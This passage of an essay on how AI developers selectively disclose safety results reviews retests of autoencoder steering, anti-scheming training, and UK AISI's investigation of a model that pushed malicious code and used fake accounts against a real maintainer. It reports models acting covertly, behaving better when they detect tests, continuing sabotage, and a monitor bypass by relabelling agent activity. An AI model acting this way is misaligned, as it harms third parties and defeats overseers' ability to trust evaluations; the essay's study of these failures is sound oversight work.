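| Asking the model in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature from the list | 0.165 | 0.695 |
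| Autoencoder feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Steering a model with autoencoders worked far worse than asking it to include a given concept. It still worked better than steering with linear probes, which are good at detecting concepts but poor at steering.

The detection scores suggest that much of the problem was the feature labels, which an automated system had written, often inaccurately. When Wu and colleagues instead used labeled examples to find the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words did almost as well, so the test may have been too easy to separate good methods from adequate ones.

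Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, rechecked the AxBench retest. They matched features to topics using people's tags on online forum posts, and tuned the strength of each feature separately. Autoencoders then came close to the AxBench score of LoRA, a form of extra training that takes relatively little compute, but still scored below prompting. However, they kept only 50 of the best matches between features and topics, after removing features that seemed unlikely to steer well. Their result therefore shows how well good features can steer, while AxBench came closer to measuring the typical feature.

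Jørgensen and Hansen also consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. For safety, the main reason to want another kind of control is that a model might ignore its instructions or a user might persuade it to abandon them. A test in which the model complies with a request to write about baseball doesn't cover either case.

In most of their early papers, developers reported features that people could interpret and measured how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce a model's activations, but didn't claim that autoencoders beat prompts or simple probes. The retests were therefore more a disappointment than a contradiction of published numbers. Of the causes in the first table, comparison with a weak alternative has the most evidence, including Google DeepMind's own negative post. There is also slight evidence of publication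 bias, since Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers in which autoencoders had failed to help with a practical task, and were surprised to find so few.

### Tests that models recognize

A retest can also repeat a mistake in the original. If a model behaves better because it recognizes a test, outsiders who use the same kind of test will get the same inflated result as the developer.

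*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, tested a way to stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from a user. The researchers trained models to reason about written principles against such behavior before acting. Across 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

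But the models' reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Schoen and colleagues found evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer, and they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the drop. Awareness probably doesn't explain the whole drop. If the training had only helped o3 recognize tests, and o3 never acted covertly in a test it recognized, it would have had to recognize about 97% of them for its rate of covert actions to fall from 13% to 0.4%.

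OpenAI trained the models and helped write the paper, so this wasn't an independent retest. Still, OpenAI published a serious reason to doubt its own success.

### Two accounts of the Mythos 5 test

The worst of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs described earlier was a hacking exercise in July 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI and Anthropic have both investigated, so outsiders can compare the developer's account of the failure with the tester's.

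At first, neither UK AISI nor Anthropic blamed the model's intentions. In August, UK AISI wrote that it couldn't yet be certain when the model had understood that its actions were real. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents". That emphasized testing conditions, and UK AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet.

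Both published longer investigations on October 23, and by then Anthropic was much more critical of its model. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that the company described the behavior as severe.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack for the institute in a simulator with no internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to that summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although when the researchers asked, it usually said the attack would harm a real person. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

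When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that the person was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such a file. All the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. Anthropic had reported similarly biased reasoning in September, when it reviewed incidents in other tests.

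Anthropic and the institute agree on the most damaging facts. Anthropic's agreement is only weak evidence of its candor, because the institute had already made the incident public. The two investigations also weren't fully separate. The teams shared and discussed their findings, and the institute used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify the results. Both organizations are giving material to METR for outside review.

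There is disagreement about why newer Claude models behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the explanation as either improved training or greater awareness of being tested. Improved training is the more flattering explanation for Anthropic because it would mean the company had largely fixed the problem.

In the institute's larger test, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, and the newer Claude models mentioned this much more often, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real.

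As with OpenAI's jailbreak prompts, the test's design may also exaggerate the improvement, because the exercises were modeled on an incident in which Mythos 5 had behaved badly. The same problem affects a comparison with the older Claude Opus 4.8. Before release, Anthropic had judged Mythos 5's behavior roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, but in these exercises Opus 4.8 attacked in only 8% of runs. It also ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs, and might have attacked more often if it had been able to continue. The gap between 60% and 8% is still large enough to suggest that Anthropic's release tests missed something important.

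### Retests that supported a developer

Some outside tests have come out well for developers. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests of four Claude models as research assistants inside an imaginary AI company. In 297 scenarios, the institute found no case of a model starting to sabotage safety research on its own. If each model went through each scenario once, its true rate of sabotage in such situations is probably below about 1%. A rate close to 1% would still mean many cases of sabotage at a company that runs millions of tasks.

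The institute also had the models take over from another model that had already begun sabotaging the work. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. The models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, which makes the good results less reassuring. An earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026), reported that none of the models it tested could reliably do this, so a test that once seemed realistic may not keep seeming realistic.

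Subhash and Josh partly confirmed another Anthropic finding, that autoencoders help people spot problems in a dataset. Ordinary probes could find the problems too, but autoencoders made the work much easier. One autoencoder feature was also better than an ordinary probe at judging sentences mislabeled in a well-known grammar dataset.

AxBench, a benchmark run mostly by people outside Google DeepMind, gives some indirect support for the company's use of probes. Linear probes scored 0.940 at detecting concepts in Gemma models. But detecting a concept in synthetic text is much easier than catching attackers who try to hide their purpose, so the result supports the general approach more than any claim about Gemini's safeguards.

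None of these tests repeated a developer's safety experiment with the same model and measure but new prompts. Without such tests, outsiders can't tell how much of a developer's reported benefit was luck.

### Which retests get published

Outside testers also publish selectively. A retest that overturns a well-known claim makes a good paper, while one that confirms it may seem hardly worth writing up. Suppose outsiders retest 100 claims and 30 fail. If they publish 80% of the failures and 20% of the confirmations, readers will see 24 failures and 14 confirmations and conclude that 63% of the claims failed, more than twice the true share.

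Testers may also have their own method to promote. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 in the same paper that reported poor results for autoencoders. They published their data and code, and their own method performed worse than prompting, so there is little sign that they rigged the comparison. But researchers usually put the most work into the method they hope will do best. Kantamneni and colleagues recommend putting equal effort into the alternatives, which would help with critics' papers as much as with developers'.

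Testers and developers also often come from the same small group of researchers. Kantamneni later coauthored Anthropic's September report on its incidents, and Engels coauthored Google DeepMind's paper on probes for Gemini. People who hope to work for a developer might test its claims less rigorously, although a critical retest doesn't seem to have hurt either of them.

The UK AI Security Institute has published both reassuring and alarming results about Claude. But in the Mythos 5 case it had a reason to focus on the model, because its own lack of containment had let the attack reach real people. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that better containment is essential but leave that topic to a separate report.

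Comparing how much developers' and academics' claims shrink, as suggested earlier, would require many more retests. Suppose developers' reported benefits shrink by 50% on average and academics' by 35%, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points across claims. Researchers would need about 110 retests of each group's claims to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to choose the claims at random and publish every result.

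## Ways to make selective disclosure harder

A remedy for selective disclosure should let someone outside the company learn what the developer tested, whatever the result. Several well-known proposals for openness would only give outsiders more detail about the results a developer chose to report.

### Registering experiments in advance

Preregistration would commit researchers to a question and an analysis before they see any results. Medicine adopted it for drug trials, though compliance has been patchy. In a forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher suggests pairing a registry with a venue that accepts negative and neutral results. Researchers would submit their plans first, and the venue would guarantee publication whatever they found. Other teams could then avoid repeating failed experiments.

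Psychology journals already offer something similar, called registered reports, which they agree to publish whatever the outcome. *An Excess of Positive Results* by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared the first hypothesis tested in each of 71 registered reports and a random sample of 152 ordinary papers, and found that positive results were far less common in the registered reports. Publication bias may not explain the whole gap. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, and researchers may prefer the format when they expect a null result.

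Registration would help even if a developer registered only the methods it already expected to work. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 methods work, and 80% of working methods and 10% of useless ones pass a test. Suppose the developer runs the test privately, registers the 24 methods that pass, and must then publish a fresh test of each. On average, 12.8 of the 16 working methods and 0.8 of the 8 useless ones will pass again, so readers can be 94% confident that a registered method that passes works. But they will see a 57% success rate among the registered methods and never hear about the other 76. Registration therefore does much more to correct exaggerated claims about the methods a developer reports than to reveal the methods the developer abandoned.

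AI developers could cheat more easily than drug companies by registering a test after running it, because their tests involve no patients or ethics committee who could contradict the stated date. An outsider could prevent this by supplying the test prompts only after the developer registers the test.

Scher lists several drawbacks. A failed experiment is almost no evidence against a method if the team was incompetent, so somebody has to check the quality of the work, and the people best able to do that may have better uses for their time. Private work would stay out of the registry. Given these drawbacks and the chances of success, Scher concludes that a registry "doesn't seem like a very good idea". That seems right for a registry of every experiment. A registry limited to tests that a developer will cite as evidence for a safeguard would need far fewer entries and would still cover the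 results that customers and regulators rely on most.

### Making failures easier to publish

Scher's cheaper suggestions are public encouragement from senior researchers and small grants for writing up negative results. The informal blogs at OpenAI and Anthropic already encourage researchers to write up failures. Even with all three, companies would still choose which failures to publish, and outsiders couldn't tell what was missing.

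A fixed rule about what to publish would give companies less room to choose which results to disclose. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for tracking, investigating and disclosing misbehavior by its models. The framework doesn't cover safety methods that fail. A similar rule for methods might require a company to publish a one-page note whenever it ended a safety project that had used more than a set amount of staff time or computing power. Someone would still have to check that the company followed the rule.

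### Weakening claims that nobody can check

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, to ask authors for an inventory of their safety claims. The inventory would cover any claim that a leading model is safe enough or its safeguards adequate, and authors would choose one of three levels of disclosure for each:

- **Public:** the authors release the prompts, code and scoring rules that others need to rerun the test.
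- **Controlled:** the authors show sensitive material to a confidential panel, which publishes a statement on whether the evidence is adequate.
- **Restricted:** nobody outside can examine the evidence, so the authors can mention the finding only as context.

For example, a company might report that 90 days of monitoring suggested no rise in incidents. Under the restricted level, it can include this result but can't use it to argue that the model is ready for release. A company that refuses all outside checks could therefore still publish, but only with a weaker conclusion.

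Most authors would need only minutes to confirm that the rules didn't apply to them, and the others might need several hours. The confidential panel would take more work. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a pilot in which five to seven members would handle at most five papers per conference. Members would be unaffiliated academics or staff of government AI institutes, and would have to step aside if they had worked with a paper's authors in the past five years.

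Authors might exaggerate how sensitive their evidence is, so reviewers could challenge the sensitivity level they chose. A company could also avoid the conference and publish on its own website. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. That is true of some research papers, but companies publish many of the most important claims in system cards, which are not peer reviewed.

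A bigger weakness is that authors would list their paper's claims but not the tests behind them. A company that tried 20 versions of a safeguard and reported only the best could still qualify for the public level by publishing all the material for that version. The conference could fix much of this by also asking authors how many versions they tried and how they chose among them.

### Evaluators inside the company

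In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a company with access to its systems, staff and records, so they can find results that the company never wrote up. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists records that evaluators could examine, including the company's test results from successive stages of training, its studies of how well its monitors work, and the evidence behind new training methods.

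METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its researchers attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring. By changing a single setting, the researcher could relabel an AI agent's activity so that the monitors ignored it. METR also found a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours. According to METR (2026), Anthropic received a 26-page report and some METR staff saw a redacted version, but more detailed findings became public only in May.

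Those findings appeared in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered a detailed questionnaire. METR didn't need their approval to publish its report, but the companies controlled which non-public information it could include. Charnock and colleagues note that the public version lacks some supporting context and doesn't mark every omission.

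The second embedded assessment was the investigation of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, four more than planned. They couldn't query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

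Sources differ on which dates were in scope for the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the team to examine only July 7 to 13. But the web version of the team's report, Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gives June 26 to July 13. Either way, the team couldn't have established whether similar incidents happened in the spring.

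OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Such a statement lets readers know whether important evidence is missing, even if they can't see it. If it is, they can treat the company's silence about it with more suspicion.

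In November, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic under similar terms. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under those terms, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removal and whether any findings depended on the removed information.

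OpenAI announced its own pilots that month with four organizations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for publication, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out those for its six-week pilot. The terms of the assessments differ in what a company can keep out of the public report:

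| Assessment | What the company can keep out | What evaluators can disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August 2026 | Any non-public information beyond the agreed scope and terms | Whether the removals mattered to the conclusions |
| METR on Anthropic's risk report, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended on it |
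| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | How removals affect the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, starting December 2026 | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

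Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people outside OpenAI's management will see any results that Transluce can't publish.

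Critics told NPR that this falls short of the employee-like access Sam Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved. After the October dismissals, staff may be cautious even in approved conversations. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for such assessments yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

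In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause in assessment contracts that would let a company block publication of the findings, though the public would still learn the assessment's purpose and dates. The clause might persuade more companies to take part. If companies used it mostly after unfavorable assessments, the public could infer that a blocked report was probably unfavorable, but wouldn't know what had gone wrong.

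Charnock and colleagues recommend against letting companies block evaluators' findings. They want evaluators to keep editorial control and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could correct errors and remove only narrowly defined sensitive information, and evaluators would disclose whether the removals affected their conclusions. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, also calls for full editorial control and a ban on payments that depend on the findings.

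Companies also want time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include this. Such a delay is sensible if attackers could exploit a weakness, but without a deadline it could become indefinite and apply only to bad news.

Developers can also be selective before evaluators arrive. Charnock and colleagues favor continuous assessments because they worry that companies may commission one-off reviews when they expect good results. OpenAI will choose which internal tests Transluce sees. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or disprove developers' safety claims, but this would not cover methods a developer has abandoned, because the developer makes no safety claims about them.

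For each safeguard that a company promotes, evaluators could report how many tests the company ran, how many versions it tried and how many results it published. Publishing these counts would reveal few secrets and no dangerous instructions. Evaluators would need access to the company's experiment logs and would have to decide what counts as a separate test, but even a rough count would help readers judge the published results.

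Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the evidence behind evaluators' verdicts should be public. In Cotra's view, it is too early to rely on auditors' private judgment because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra was one of the METR researchers who investigated OpenAI. A private inspection is still much better than none for limiting selective disclosure, provided the inspectors can report that important results are missing.

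### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require some disclosure about severe risks, but none requires a developer to publish a list of all the safety methods it has tested.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of the risk assessments done under that framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers only have to summarize the results, and each company decides in its framework which assessments to run. A company could report that a model's overall risk was low without mentioning ten failed attempts to build a better monitor.

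The law's rules on incidents are narrower still. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office within 15 days. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but not if this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If a company advertised the one test its safeguard passed and concealed four serious failures, the state might argue that the statement was misleading. That would be much harder to argue if the company had said nothing about the safeguard. Companies can redact trade secrets and security information from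 published documents, but they must explain why and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

The RAISE Act was originally stronger on this point. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to record specific tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. It also prohibited false statements and knowing, materially misleading omissions in the required documents. But when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, lawmakers had agreed to amendments bringing it closer to California's law. Developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents, and the law was due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

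The EU code covers test results in more detail, but most of the information goes to regulators. Developers that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report, including test results, on each model that poses systemic risk. They must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which prevents them from showing regulators only the most flattering examples. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The code also calls for independent external evaluators to test models.

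Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU AI Act behind it is binding. From August 2026, the act lets the European Commission fine a general-purpose AI developer that responds to a formal request with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. Sending only favorable test results could count as incomplete. But the Commission has to request the results first, so it helps if it knows they exist.

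Illinois's SB 315 (2026) requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, according to Charnock and colleagues. An auditor could discover that a company had broken its own framework, but would have no obvious reason to search for failed methods that the framework never mentioned.

### Objections and replies

Some results are too dangerous to publish in full. Scher worries that researchers who registered an experiment might feel obliged to publish a harmful finding, and that a registered study with no published result could itself attract attention. Scher doubts the further argument that a registry omitting a whole dangerous topic would leave an obvious gap for others to explore, since the same objection would apply to any clear map of the research. A confidential panel could inspect the dangerous material while the public learned only that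 the experiment took place and whether the method worked. If even that information would help attackers, the panel could approve a delay, applying the same standard to favorable results.

A registry of experiments makes trade secrets harder to protect, because the titles might reveal a company's plans. The registry could publish the date of each entry immediately and the contents a year later, so readers would know how many results to expect. The company could still add trivial entries to make unfavorable ones harder to notice, so outsiders would need to check a sample of entries against internal records.

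Paperwork could also discourage testing, because a researcher who must fill out a form before trying an idea may not bother. Henry's model of biased researchers gives another reason to expect less testing when others can see it. The rule should therefore exempt early exploration. Researchers could try ideas freely while the company's computers logged their runs automatically, and register a plan only for the final test that the company intended to cite. Companies would also save effort if all evaluators used the same forms and contracts, as Charnock and colleagues suggest for the contracts.

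Researchers may ignore a registry, as many drug researchers did until leading medical journals refused to publish unregistered trials. AI conferences could set a similar condition, but it wouldn't apply to company blogs or system cards. When buying AI systems, governments and large customers could refuse to consider a test of a safeguard unless the developer had registered it in advance and let an outside evaluator confirm how many other tests the developer had run.
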